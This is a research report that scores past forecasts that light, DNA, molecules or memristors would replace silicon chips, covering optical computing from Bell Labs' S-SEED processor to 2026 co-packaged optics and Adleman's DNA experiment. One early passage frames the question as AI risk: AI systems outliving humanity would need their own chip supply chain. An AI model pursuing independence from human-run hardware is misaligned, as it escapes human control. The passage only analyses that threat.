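# Track record of forecasts that optical, DNA, molecular and memristor computing would replace silicon

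## What it means to replace silicon, and how to score a forecast

Nearly every computer today runs on silicon chips, and researchers have proposed substitutes for about as long as the chips have existed. *The Long History of Molecular Electronics* (Choi and Mody, 2009) traces one line of proposals back to the late 1950s. The favoured substitute was light in the 1980s, DNA in the 1990s, single molecules around 2000, and after 2008 the memristor, a device that stores a bit as high or low electrical resistance. Many supporters of these ideas said when they expected silicon to be replaced. Most of those dates have passed, so we can check how often the forecasts were right and how soon the technologies they described arrived.

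A forecast is hard to score when it predicts both a gain in performance and the technology that will deliver it. In 1990 Alan Huang of Bell Labs told the Associated Press that by the end of the decade supercomputers could contain more light-based components than electronic ones and could run at least 100 times faster than the machines of the day. An article in Communications of the ACM revisited that prediction about 25 years later. Clock rates had risen nearly a hundredfold by 2000, but entirely through electronics, so the forecast would count as a success only if it were scored on speed rather than on the use of light.

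The answer matters for AI risk because AI systems run on silicon chips from a few very complex factories. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in January 2026 that AIs could not outlive humanity without running their own hardware supply chain, whether today's or a different one. A substitute for silicon that matured quickly would remove the dependence on those factories.

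### Silicon and the work it does

A computer's substrate is the physical medium in which it stores and processes information. Phones use silicon, which the proposals above would replace with light, DNA or another medium.

The basic part of a silicon chip is the transistor, an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one contact controls whether current can pass between two others. CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) has been the standard way of building chips from transistors since the 1980s. It pairs two opposite kinds of transistor, so that when one is on, the other is off. Very little current flows except at the instant of switching, so engineers can crowd billions of transistors together without overheating the chip. Almost all commercial chips are silicon, and most use CMOS, according to Chris Lee's *What comes after silicon* (2017).

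Logic circuits take in bits, combine them and put out new ones, which is what people usually mean by computing. Processors are logic chips. Logic made up about 42% of world chip sales in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (2023). Memory holds the bits until a circuit needs them. Some kinds lose their contents when the power goes off, but flash memory, used in phones and memory cards, keeps them. Interconnect is the wiring, from the microscopic lines between transistors up to the cables between machines.

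It helps to consider these functions separately, because a substrate can be very good at one and poor at another. Beams of light pass through each other almost without effect, which makes them well suited to carrying signals, and optical fibre has replaced copper on long-distance telephone and data routes. The same property makes logic harder, because one signal has to change another, so an optical circuit generally needs a material through which the beams can interact.

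About 90% of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026). Chipmakers print the finest patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML spent 20 years developing these machines with its partners and suppliers, and each one has around 100,000 parts. No other company sells them, as TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* confirms for last year.

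A new substrate would not automatically do away with all this. When IBM tried to build computers from superconductors in the 1970s and early 1980s, its engineers made the circuits on silicon wafers with the silicon industry's printing methods, because nobody had better ones. The historian Cyrus Mody, in *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials*, describes how the project increasingly depended on specialists in silicon, the technology it was supposed to replace.

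Silicon has also kept improving. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, plotted how many components the company's engineers could fit on a chip at the lowest cost per component. From just five data points, he projected 65,000 components by 1975, a doubling every 12 months. The industry kept to that projection, and in 1975 Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. This projection, known as Moore's law, describes what the industry achieved and is not a law of physics.

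The revised pace held up well. Live Science's *Science history* compares the 65,000 components with a 2024 chip that has 4 trillion transistors. That is about 26 doublings in 49 years, or one every 1.9 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the trend, since the 2024 chip is the size of a dinner plate. Because silicon keeps improving, anyone who develops a rival has to beat the silicon of the year in which the rival goes on sale.

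### Four rungs from laboratory to replacement

"Replace" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about old forecasts comes from switching between those meanings. Ordering them into four levels helps keep them separate.

The lowest level is demonstration, which means a working device or small circuit in a laboratory, not for sale. IBM's superconducting project had reached this level by 1967, with a working circuit that stored a bit. Its switches, called Josephson junctions, could flip in trillionths of a second. The project later grew to about 125 staff and a budget of $20 million a year. In 1980 an internal study estimated that another decade of development might make the chips three to six times faster than silicon ones. A second study in 1983 found a smaller advantage, and IBM cancelled the programme that September.

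Outsiders tend to read too much into a demonstration. In a 2010 commentary summarised by Communications of the ACM, David Miller of Stanford University pointed out that research devices almost never meet all the conditions for a large system. Each device must drive several others, produce a signal as strong and clean as the one it received, and prevent anything at its output from disturbing its input. Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, wrote in 1992 that only the relay, the vacuum tube and the transistor had proved good enough for building large computers.

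The next category is the niche product, which people buy for a limited purpose while silicon keeps the main market. Gallium arsenide is the classic example. Its supporters promoted it for decades as theoretically superior to silicon, but Mody finds that it and similar compounds ended up in lasers, light-emitting diodes and some solar cells.

A volume product is one that factories make in large numbers for an ordinary market, while silicon still performs most of the same function. Silicon carbide power chips, which carmakers increasingly use in electric vehicles, are on or near this rung, though they handle electric power rather than information.

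The top rung is displacement, in which the new substrate takes over most of a function (logic, memory or wiring) that silicon electronics used to perform. The definition says "most" because even the transistor did not replace the vacuum tube completely. It displaced the tube about as thoroughly as anything in the history of computing, but Mody points out that the change was gradual and that tubes survive in high-end audio equipment.

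### Scoring a forecast

A usable record of a forecast includes the speaker, the date, the exact claim and the due date (the year by which the event was supposed to happen). The scorer translates the claim into a rung and a function, then compares it with what had happened by December 2026.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a physicist told a newspaper in 1995 that salt-crystal chips would do most of the processing in desktop computers within ten years. A few salt-crystal switches already worked in laboratories at the time. The forecast's rung is displacement, its function is logic and its due date is 2005. Its mark depends on what actually happened.

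| Mark | Rule | A history that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The substrate reaches the forecast rung, in the forecast function, by the due date | Most desktop processors sold in 2004 are salt crystal |
| Late | The same thing happens after the due date | Most desktop processors sold in 2015 are salt crystal |
| Partial | The substrate reaches only a lower rung, or succeeds in a different function | From 2008 a company sells salt-crystal memory for satellites |
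| Missed | None of these has happened | Laboratories are still publishing better salt-crystal switches |
| Unscorable | The forecast has no date, or no claim that anyone could test | The physicist said only that salt crystals would "transform computing" |

A forecast earns a "partial" only if the substrate reached a lower rung that it had not yet reached when the forecaster spoke. Otherwise the physicist would earn a partial for switches that already existed in 1995, and hardly any forecast could miss. If the speaker gave a range of years, the later end is the due date. If the speaker said "could" instead of "will", the forecast still gets a mark, with the hedge noted beside it. A "miss" can change to a "late" if the event eventually happens.

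Most collections of old forecasts contain many that can't be scored. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this happened depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Muehlhauser also found that long-range forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so readers often can't tell a wild guess from a firm conviction.

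Other scorers have used different criteria, and the choice greatly affects the result. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior Army scientists grade 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction earned full credit if the technology existed as a tested prototype, was on sale somewhere, or was in use, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76. When they instead counted every prediction that had pointed to a promising and active line of research, the figure rose to 89%.

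They recommend judging a technology by its readiness, because adoption also depends on markets and competitors. That makes sense for weapons, which may sit unused until there is a war, but not for claims about replacing silicon, which are claims about the market. Under the readiness rule, a single salt-crystal processor on sale anywhere would largely vindicate the physicist. Under the "promising research" rule, almost no forecast about a new substrate could fail. The partial mark keeps the useful part of their graded scale without counting a niche product as a replacement.

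Scoring rules also differ on timing. According to Kott and Perconti, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) required the event to fall within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For the salt-crystal forecast, that means any time from 2002 to 2008. Only 14% of forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead passed. Marking lateness separately is stricter about the deadline, but unlike a pass-or-fail test, it distinguishes an expert who predicted the right event in the wrong year from one who predicted the wrong event. Fye et al. found that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. They also found that forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late, so if nearly all forecasts about new substrates are too optimistic, they differ from technology forecasts in general.

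### Biases in the record

No scoring rule can correct for a biased sample of forecasts. People remember a spectacular failure far better than a modest forecast that came true, and anyone who looks for old predictions about DNA computers will find the spectacular ones first. Muehlhauser complains that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, each side lists the anecdotes that suit it. The share of hits among famous forecasts is therefore an unreliable guide to the base rate, the share of all forecasts of a given kind that came true. A list of forecasts also leaves out the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, a gap Kott and Perconti admit in their own study.

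Enthusiasts also leave a larger written record than doubters do. Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist who spent much of his career assessing proposed successors to the transistor, listed several abandoned schemes, including logic built from tunnel diodes and from flowing fluids. He thought such schemes got more attention than they deserved because their promoters advertised the strengths and kept quiet about the weaknesses, while potential critics had little reason to speak up early on. If he was right, the written record overstates how optimistic experts were as a group.

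Reporters can also distort a forecast by dropping its conditions. A scientist may say that a device might one day help with certain calculations if several problems can be solved, and the story may run under a headline about it replacing the silicon chip. Scoring direct quotations as the scientist's forecasts and paraphrases as the publication's partly corrects for this. Scholars can also drop conditions on purpose, as Kott and Perconti did when they removed the "if" clauses from their 81 predictions to have something definite to grade.

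Sceptical forecasts have to be scored the same way. The chip industry's 2005 roadmap called for successors to CMOS within a decade. *Alternatives to Silicon*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, judged it very unlikely that they would be ready in time. That counts as a hit, since no other technology had taken over logic by 2015 and none has since. But it was a fairly easy forecast, because where change is rare, someone who always says "not yet" will nearly always be right. That person deserves less credit than someone who correctly named the year of a change.

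The record should also include predictions of silicon's decline, because they supplied much of the reason for funding its rivals. The journalist John Pavlus wrote in Scientific American in 2015 that silicon scaling, the steady shrinking of transistors, had "less than a decade left to live". That gives a clear deadline but leaves unclear what would count as the end of scaling. Chipmakers later introduced generations that they label 5 and 3 nanometres, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that such labels no longer correspond to any physical dimension of the chip. If scaling means that each generation packs in more transistors than the last, Pavlus's forecast was wrong. A defender could reply that the old kind of shrinking had already ended, and Pavlus's wording does not settle which meaning he intended.

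## Optical computing: forecasts of the 1980s and early 1990s

Researchers have tried to compute with light since the late 1950s, when some experimented with mercury-arc lamps and sunlight. The laser gave them a much better beam, and IBM spent four years and $100 million on a machine in which laser beams would operate the switches. The switching took too much energy and the devices often overheated, according to Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light* (1990), and IBM largely gave up.

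New materials and the Cold War revived the idea of optical computing in the 1980s. In 1986, Koepp wrote in *And Now, the Age of Light* that an optical computer might be the only machine powerful enough for President Reagan's proposed missile defence. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union was spending four to ten times as much as the United States on optical computing. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, was doing more research in optics than in electronics. But in the April 1986 issue of *Optics & Photonics News*, David Casasent of Carnegie Mellon University admitted that industry generally thought the field had produced only "cute ideas and much promise".

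### What light seemed to offer

The argument for optical computing that most readers saw was speed. *Time* reported that photons, the particles of light, travel about ten times as fast as electrons. This difference matters less than it seems, because signals in a wire travel as pulses at almost the speed of light, even though individual electrons drift slowly. The delay comes from charging the wire, as *Communications of the ACM* explained. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) uses the journalist H. L. Mencken's phrase "neat, plausible, and wrong" to describe the speed-of-light explanation.

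A better argument for optical computing was that light beams can cross without disturbing one another. Each wire on a chip needs its own path, but a single lens can carry thousands of beams through the same space at once, so an optical machine might work on thousands of bits in parallel. Electronic processors also handle information faster than they can send it to one another, according to a National Academies report on photonics. An optical machine might ease that bottleneck.

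A few optical machines already worked on whole pictures at once. An optical correlator looks for a given shape in an image. Its lens separates coarse detail from fine detail by bending the light (mathematically, a Fourier transform). The light then passes through a filter computed from the shape, and a bright spot appears wherever the shape occurs. Radar engineers had used a related optical processor since 1960 to turn echoes into pictures. These machines are analog, so the brightness of the light represents a number, and small errors can build up from step to step. They gave optical computing a niche product well before the 1980s. Forecasters in that decade had a much harder goal in mind, a digital optical computer that could run any program.

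### How one beam can switch another

In a transistor, a small charge easily controls a current because electrons repel each other strongly. An optical switch has to rely on the material where two beams meet. The first beam alters the material, which changes how much of the second gets through.

Scientific American's *The Optical Computer* (1983) reported that an "optical analogue of the transistor" already existed. Three years later Koepp credited AT&T with producing the first one. There were several candidates, and the self-electro-optic-effect device (SEED) from David Miller and colleagues at Bell Labs got furthest. They described it in 1984 and an improved version, the symmetric SEED (S-SEED), in 1988, according to *Optical logic?*, a Stanford University page about Miller's work.

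A SEED contains a stack of very thin layers of gallium arsenide and a related compound. The amount of light the stack absorbs depends on the voltage across it. The absorbed light frees electrons, which produce a current that changes the voltage. An S-SEED has two such stacks side by side, wired so that they divide a fixed voltage between them.

Two weak beams, one on each window, store a bit. The window with the brighter beam produces more current, so the voltage across it falls and it turns dark, while its neighbour turns clear. The pair then stays that way. To read the bit, the device is lit with two stronger beams of equal brightness, one on each window. One comes out brighter, and which one it is determines whether the next switch receives a 1 or a 0. With some extra beams, the same device can work as a logic gate.

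So the "optical transistor" was partly electronic. The first beam moves charge, and the charge controls the second beam.

Every switch of this kind needs a laser to supply fresh light for each output, and it absorbs part of that light as heat. It also takes up space, because engineers cannot easily confine light to a region much smaller than its wavelength, which is around a micrometre. Miller's switches were up to 10 micrometres across, and Time called them the world's tiniest. The gap in density between optical and silicon components has since become very large. McMahon puts the density of components on flat photonic chips at up to about a million per square centimetre, compared with some 10 billion transistors on a silicon chip.

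### The Bell Labs processor

Alan Huang, who headed optical computing research at Bell Labs, spent five years turning these switches into a processor. At one of his lectures a third of the audience had walked out, and at another some scientists had heckled him. In early 1990 he and AT&T showed reporters a working machine, a tabletop arrangement of lasers, lenses and prisms.

*Optical Digital Computers*, a short Bell Labs status report from February 1990, describes four arrays of S-SEEDs, of which the team was using 6 by 8 devices at a time. The processor ran at one million cycles per second, which Tech Monitor noted was slower than most personal computers. It had no permanent memory and could only count. The team had connected only a small fraction of the thousands of switches on its chips.

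AT&T's scientists predicted a device running at several hundred million cycles per second "in the near future", according to InfoWorld (1990). They had some basis for this, because the team had already run single gates at two billion cycles per second. But that took so much laser power that they could run large arrays only at slower speeds, and a useful computer needed a large array of fast gates.

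Later in 1990, Bell Labs shrank the tabletop optics onto a quartz disk one inch across and an eighth of an inch thick, and described the result as easy to manufacture, Tech Monitor reported. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where four of the Bell Labs scientists had previously worked, had a rival processor with 15 by 15 elements that was slower but cheaper than the Bell Labs processor.

Other researchers were divided. Casasent called Huang's machine "an important first step". One scientist, whom Time did not name, compared Huang to the boy who cried wolf. Bernard Soffer of Hughes Aircraft raised the most useful objection. He thought retooling would be worthwhile only if optical machines beat electronic ones by a factor of ten to 100, a margin that Huang's processor came nowhere near.

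### Testing the S-SEED

The S-SEED was a better switch than readers might infer from Huang's counting machine. *Are optical transistors the logical next step?* (Miller, 2010) lists the conditions an optical device must meet before engineers can build large logic systems from it. Four of the conditions apply to all logic devices, including electronic ones.

| Criterion | What it requires | The S-SEED |
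|---|---|---|
| Cascadability | The output of one switch has the right form to be the input of the next | Passes: input and output beams have the same wavelength |
| Fan-out | One output can drive at least two inputs | Passes: weak beams set the switch and stronger ones read it |
| Signal restoration | Each stage cleans up the signal | Passes: the output comes from fresh laser beams |
| Input-output isolation | Light reflected back into an output does not act as an input | Passes: the switch receives its input and delivers its output at different times |

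Miller added two conditions that optical devices often fail to meet. A switch should work without very precise adjustment, and its signals should stay readable after losing some light along the way. If a bright beam means 1 and a dim beam means 0, a 1 that has faded may be mistaken for a 0. The S-SEED avoids this by comparing two beams, which normally fade together.

Miller judged that only the S-SEED had apparently ever met the conditions well enough for large systems. He had helped to invent it, but the claim has good support. By 1993 his Bell Labs colleagues had built a six-stage switching network from S-SEEDs, showing that working optical logic systems with more than 60,000 light beams were feasible.

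The S-SEED fell short on energy, size and cost. In 2010 Miller estimated that one operation in silicon logic used about a femtojoule (a millionth of a billionth of a joule) in total, and he expected future transistors to need only a few per cent of that. A few per cent of a femtojoule is the energy of a few hundred photons at most, and almost no optical switch works with so few.

Energy use also weakens the claim that optical switches would be faster. A transistor can switch in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), which is far shorter than any computer's clock cycle. Engineers run large chips more slowly mainly because they would otherwise overheat. An optical switch that used more energy than a transistor would reach that heat limit at a lower clock speed, however fast it was in the laboratory.

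### How the forecasts turned out

The table applies the marking rules from the previous section to the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Due date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, 1983: an optical computer might perform a trillion operations per second | None | Unscorable |
| Hyatt Gibbs, physicist, 1986: the central processors of the fastest computers may use optical pulses | 2006 | Partial |
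| Alan Huang, 1990: about 30% of supercomputers will use optical interconnections | 1995 | Late |
| Alan Huang, 1990: supercomputers could have more photonic than electronic components | 2000 | Partial |
| Joseph Goodman, Stanford engineer, 1990: no commercial general-purpose optical computer before 2000 | 2000 | Hit |
| Gordon Bell, computer designer, 1992: optical switching will come perhaps a decade before an optical computer | None | Unscorable |

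Gibbs made his forecast in the special issue of Optics & Photonics News, and hedged it with "may" and "could very well be". Nothing like it had happened by 2006, or by 2016, when Athale and Psaltis wrote in *Optical Computing* that optics was still not widely accepted for processing information. The forecast was a miss for processing, and gets a partial only because the rules give credit for success in a different function, and light later took over many of the links between computers.

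The same goes for Huang's more ambitious claim. Laser Focus World's *Optics do not always compute* (June 2000) found that correlators were the only optical computers on the market and that a general-purpose one remained "elusive". Supercomputers eventually used photonic parts in their cables, but these parts have never come close to outnumbering transistors.

Huang also predicted that computer makers would soon replace the wiring inside their machines with optical circuits. According to Miller, optical links were in use between the cabinets of large systems by 2010, so Huang appears to have been right about the change but perhaps 10 or 15 years too early. If a fibre-optic network cable at the back of the machine counts as an optical interconnection, his timing may have been nearly right.

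Scientific American gave no date for its trillion operations, AT&T said only "near future", and Time gave no date for its suggestion that optical computers could be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the best supercomputers of 1990. Much of the excitement in the press rested on claims like these, which no later event could prove wrong.

Goodman, who had once taught Huang, told Time that the first commercial general-purpose optical computer would appear "between the year 2000 and infinity", and perhaps closer to infinity. Under the usual rule, the later end of a range is the due date, so this forecast never comes due. But the joke includes a testable claim, that nobody would sell such a computer before 2000, and Goodman was right. His forecast was safer than Huang's, though it took some nerve for a pioneer of the field to make it in the same month as AT&T's announcement.

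Bell, who had led the development of the VAX computer, said the best use of optical computing would be in switching systems for fibre-optic links, according to Elon University's database of old predictions. His forecast put switching before general-purpose computing but gave no starting date, so it can't be counted as a hit, though the order has held. By the mid-2010s telephone companies were routing light of different wavelengths to different destinations without first converting it to electricity. More than ten years later there is still no general-purpose optical computer. Bell also thought that a technology takes roughly a decade to get from the laboratory to common use, which would have made optical logic common around 2000.

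IBM's view from the 1960s may have been the most accurate. Tech Monitor reported in 1990 that IBM's scientists had concluded that computing with light uses more energy than computing with electricity, and that light was good for transmission and connections but not much else. The reporter added that this conclusion could prove "a very expensive mistake" if AT&T was right.

### The links that light took over

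To send a bit along an ordinary wire, the transmitter has to charge the wire to the signal voltage, which takes more energy the longer the wire is. A pulse of light only has to deliver enough energy to charge the detector at the far end. Light's advantage for connections therefore grows with distance, and it took over the longest links first.

In 1986 telephone companies were already laying fibre as fast as they could. Koepp reported that one strand could carry as many conversations as 625 copper wires. A planned transatlantic fibre cable would handle 38,000 calls at once, compared with 9,000 for a conventional cable. Optical links later reached the cabinets of large computer systems by 2010 and the boards inside some advanced systems by the mid-2010s. Most connections between chips on a board were still electrical then.

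The latest step is co-packaged optics. In a data centre, boxes called switches pass data between machines. Until recently, plug-in modules at the edge of each switch converted electrical signals to light, so the signals lost most of their power crossing a circuit board to reach them. Co-packaged optics puts the converter next to the switch chip. By NVIDIA's figures, this cuts the electrical loss from 22 decibels to about 4, so around 40% of the signal's power reaches the converter instead of less than 1%.

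Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, moved its co-packaged Ethernet switch into full production in August 2026. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* reports Nvidia's claim that the design uses a fifth of the power and a quarter as many lasers. The cloud company Lambda had already put a sister product into service in June, according to Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics*. Broadcom is shipping a competing switch in limited numbers, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

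This makes co-packaged optics a volume product, or very nearly one, 36 years after Huang said optical circuits would soon replace the wiring inside computers. Tu (2026), in *CPO nears mass production*, writes that the need to align the optical parts precisely, manufacturing yield, and the difficulty of repairs could still slow it down. When a converter packaged beside the switch chip fails, it is harder to get at than a plug-in module, which is easy to swap.

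Optical switching, Bell's candidate, has also reached the data centre. Google uses 136-port switches in which mirrors redirect the light itself. In October, Downing (2026) reported in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* that PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, has a laboratory chip that does a similar job with eight ports. These devices steer beams under electronic control and do no arithmetic.

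### Optical processors in 2025 and 2026

People who build optical processors today have mostly given up on the 1980s goal of a general-purpose optical computer. McMahon considers fast general-purpose optical processors "out of reach", because they would have to be free of errors and nobody knows how to achieve that without digital logic. Most current designs are analog, like the old correlators, and specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, consist largely of such multiplications and tolerate small errors.

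Passing a beam of light through a filter can multiply two numbers. The beam's brightness represents one number, the fraction of light the filter lets through represents the other, and the brightness of the light that emerges represents their product. A detector that collects several such beams adds the products.

Two companies published processors of this general type in Nature in April 2025. Lightelligence's processor has more than 16,000 photonic components and multiplies a list of 64 numbers by a 64-by-64 table. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports that it solves a type of optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processing units (GPUs), the silicon chips that do most AI work.

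Lightmatter's processor, which has four 128-by-128 cores, runs real neural networks, though they are small by current standards. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, by Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work for Lightelligence, reports that on one image-recognition test it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of standard high-precision arithmetic. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second, so a partly optical machine has now passed Scientific American's trillion. It uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, while the latest GPUs reach up to 4.5 trillion. The GPU figure is for 8-bit numbers and Lightmatter's is for a 16-bit format, but halving the GPU figure to allow for this would still leave the GPUs well ahead.

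Lightmatter's chief executive, Nicholas Harris, said the work showed that "you can build a computer that's not based on transistors". According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the processor, which is designed to compute with light, contains over 200,000 photonic components and 50 billion transistors, or roughly 250,000 transistors per photonic component.

Lightmatter has put its main effort into connecting chips rather than into the processor. In *A New Kind of Computer*, a post about the processor, the company described the work as research and said that the problem to solve today was connecting millions of chips. The products that Lightmatter (2026) unveiled in October included co-packaged optics and the lasers that supply their light. Bell Labs' optical logic researchers had reached much the same conclusion about the future of their own work.

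Microsoft has the boldest projection. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that multiplies with light and does the rest with analog electronics. The signal goes round a loop about every 20 nanoseconds until the answer settles. The researchers estimate that a large version would perform 500 trillion operations per second per watt, over 100 times as many as a GPU. The machine they built has 16 tiny light sources and holds 256 weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It can handle 4,096 weights by running problems in pieces. The estimate assumes 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the machine holds at once, and the researchers say practical applications would need hundreds of millions to billions. Huang's team also extrapolated far from a small working machine, though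 Microsoft's researchers at least show how they calculated their estimate.

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, is closest to having a commercial product. It launched a photonic processor in 2025 and offers access to its hardware through a pilot with the hosting company IONOS. In November 2026 it showed a newer model working beside an AMD GPU and running one computationally heavy step of a language model. The company gave no speed or energy measurements for the demonstration. It describes its chips as co-processors that complement ordinary ones, and it plans to offer commercial systems that combine both models of its photonic processor in the second half of 2027. Optical processors are thus somewhere between a demonstration and a niche product.

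All of this hardware still depends on silicon factories. Lightelligence and Lightmatter had both their photonic and electronic chips made with standard CMOS processes, and Nvidia developed its optical switches with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Microsoft's machine uses silicon light detectors and ordinary electronic components, although its light sources are gallium nitride.

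Lasers are the main exception. The ones in optical links need indium phosphide, which is in short supply. The head of the laser maker Lumentum warned in July 2026 that the shortage could become worse than the one in memory chips, according to *輝達宣布共同封裝光學元件進入量產階段* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese business news service 台灣產經新聞網. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in Lumentum that March to secure its supply, and another $2 billion in the rival laser maker Coherent. Lumentum's new factory in North Carolina will not reach volume production until mid-2028.

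## DNA computing: forecasts of the 1990s

DNA computing began with one experiment, which Leonard Adleman of the University of Southern California published in November 1994, and forecasts followed within months. Virtually nobody had worked on the idea before, according to Fischetti's *Digital soup*. Optical computing, by contrast, had decades of work behind it when reporters took it up in the 1980s. Martyn Amos, who wrote a doctoral thesis on DNA computing in the 1990s, recalls "a bit of a gold rush" of papers proposing DNA solutions to hard problems in Genome Technology's *Petri Dish Processing*.

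A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C with G, so a strand sticks to its complement, a strand whose bases pair with its own. One test tube can hold trillions of strands, all pairing at the same time, and biologists already had enzymes for copying, cutting and joining them.

### Seven cities in a test tube

Adleman's puzzle was to determine whether a map of seven cities connected by one-way roads contained a Hamiltonian path, which is a route that starts in a given city, ends in another given city, and enters every other city exactly once. Newspapers usually described it as the travelling salesman problem, but that problem is to find the shortest route, and Adleman's puzzle did not involve distances. Every known method for finding Hamiltonian paths can take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

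Adleman (1994), in *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, gave each city a random sequence of 20 DNA bases. Each road's strand combined the last ten bases of the city it left with the first ten of the city it entered, except that roads at the two ends of the route included the whole sequence of the end city. Strands complementary to the city sequences served as splints. The splint for city 3 held the road from 2 to 3 against the road from 3 to 4, and an enzyme then joined the two.

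Adleman mixed about 30 trillion copies of each road strand with the splints and left the mixture at room temperature for four hours. The strands joined at random into longer molecules, each encoding a route. With so many copies, at least one molecule very likely encoded the right route.

The remaining steps removed wrong routes. Adleman first used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard way of copying a chosen piece of DNA, to multiply only the molecules that began with the first city and ended with the last. He then used an electric field to pull the product through a gel, in which short molecules travel faster than long ones, and cut out the band at 140 bases, the length of a route with seven stops.

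Some seven-stop routes visit one city twice and miss another. To remove them, Adleman attached the complement of city 1's DNA sequence to magnetic beads, kept the strands that stuck, and repeated this for cities 2 to 5. A final round of PCR showed that some molecules remained and which route they encoded.

The laboratory work took about seven days. The map was small enough to solve by eye, as Adleman pointed out, and an ordinary PC could have solved it in less than a second. Begley nevertheless wrote in *Computing is in Their Genes* that the job had taken a week "instead of years for an electronic computer".

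### The figures that caused the excitement

The paper ended with estimates of what DNA might do on a larger scale, which impressed people more than its solution to the seven-city problem.

| | DNA, as Adleman estimated it | Electronics in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10¹⁴ in the joining step, and perhaps 10²⁰ with more DNA | 10¹² per second in the fastest supercomputers |
| Operations per joule of energy | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁹ |
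| Storage | 1 bit per cubic nanometre | 1 bit per 10¹² cubic nanometres of videotape |

An "operation" in the DNA column is one strand joining another. Nobody chooses which strands join, and most of the resulting routes are useless. An electronic processor can add, compare or multiply as its program requires, but Adleman thought multiplying two 100-digit numbers with the enzymes of the day would be "a daunting task". He noted in Scientific American (1998) that no molecular machine for playing chess seemed to have evolved, and he was limited to the tools that cells had evolved.

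The energy figure covers only the joining reaction. Adleman expected the other steps, such as making and copying the strands, to use little energy compared with a supercomputer. *A molecular assessment of the practical potential of DNA-based computation* (Polak and Keung, 2023) describes an experiment in which a DNA system used roughly a tenth of the energy of an electronic one, whereas Adleman's figures had suggested one 20-billionth.

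Adleman's storage figure of one bit per cubic nanometre, or 10²⁴ bits per litre, leaves out the water around the DNA. Times Higher Education's *DNA speeds computers* (1996) gave 10¹⁷ bits per litre for DNA and 10¹² for magnetic storage. That made DNA 100,000 times denser than magnetic storage, but ten million times less dense than Adleman's figure implied.

DNA computing was highly parallel, but each step was extremely slow. Dan Boneh, then at Princeton University, told the same newspaper that a DNA computer might have 10¹⁷ processors, each performing one operation an hour, while a conventional machine might have 100 processors, each performing 10¹¹ operations an hour. The DNA computer would therefore be 10,000 times faster, but only on a problem that could be split into an enormous number of identical pieces.

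### What people forecast, and when

Adleman thought it "conceivable" that molecules might compete with electronics "in the near term" on problems like the route puzzle. He said one could only speculate about the long term, then imagined a general-purpose computer made of a single large molecule and the enzymes acting on it. When critics wrote to Science the following spring, he replied that it was too early for great optimism or great pessimism.

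At Princeton, Boneh, Dunworth and Lipton estimated in *Breaking DES using a molecular computer* that a DNA computer could find a key to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks and governments used, in about four months of work. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. Adleman, Rothemund and colleagues then described an attack that might need only a table-top machine and about a gram of DNA.

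The four-month estimate covered only the search for a DES key on a working DNA computer, and nobody built one that could do it. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine using silicon chips.

Other researchers ruled out DNA for everyday computers from the start. In *Will Future Computers Be Made of DNA?*, Baum (1996) wrote that a DNA processor would "never replace your Pentium", because each basic operation took hours. Baum, of the electronics company NEC, hoped DNA might instead do in six months what would take the best supercomputer millions of years. But he admitted nobody had yet found a worthwhile problem that DNA would solve faster than any other method.

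Kari's *From Micro-soft to Bio-soft* (1997) made a stronger forecast than most, suggesting that DNA computers "might well be the successors of electronic computers". Part of the argument was that biomolecules seemed a more natural medium than electricity because living things already store information in molecules, but this is a weak reason to expect biomolecules to be good at arithmetic.

*Curious Scientist Opens Door to Computing with DNA*, a 1995 Associated Press story in The Roanoke Times, reported that DNA should solve some problems a million times faster than electronic computers. In January 2000, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists tap DNA to try to build 'perfect computer'* said that a DNA-covered piece of glass in Wisconsin "could hold the future of computers", but later added that DNA would probably never replace desktop PCs.

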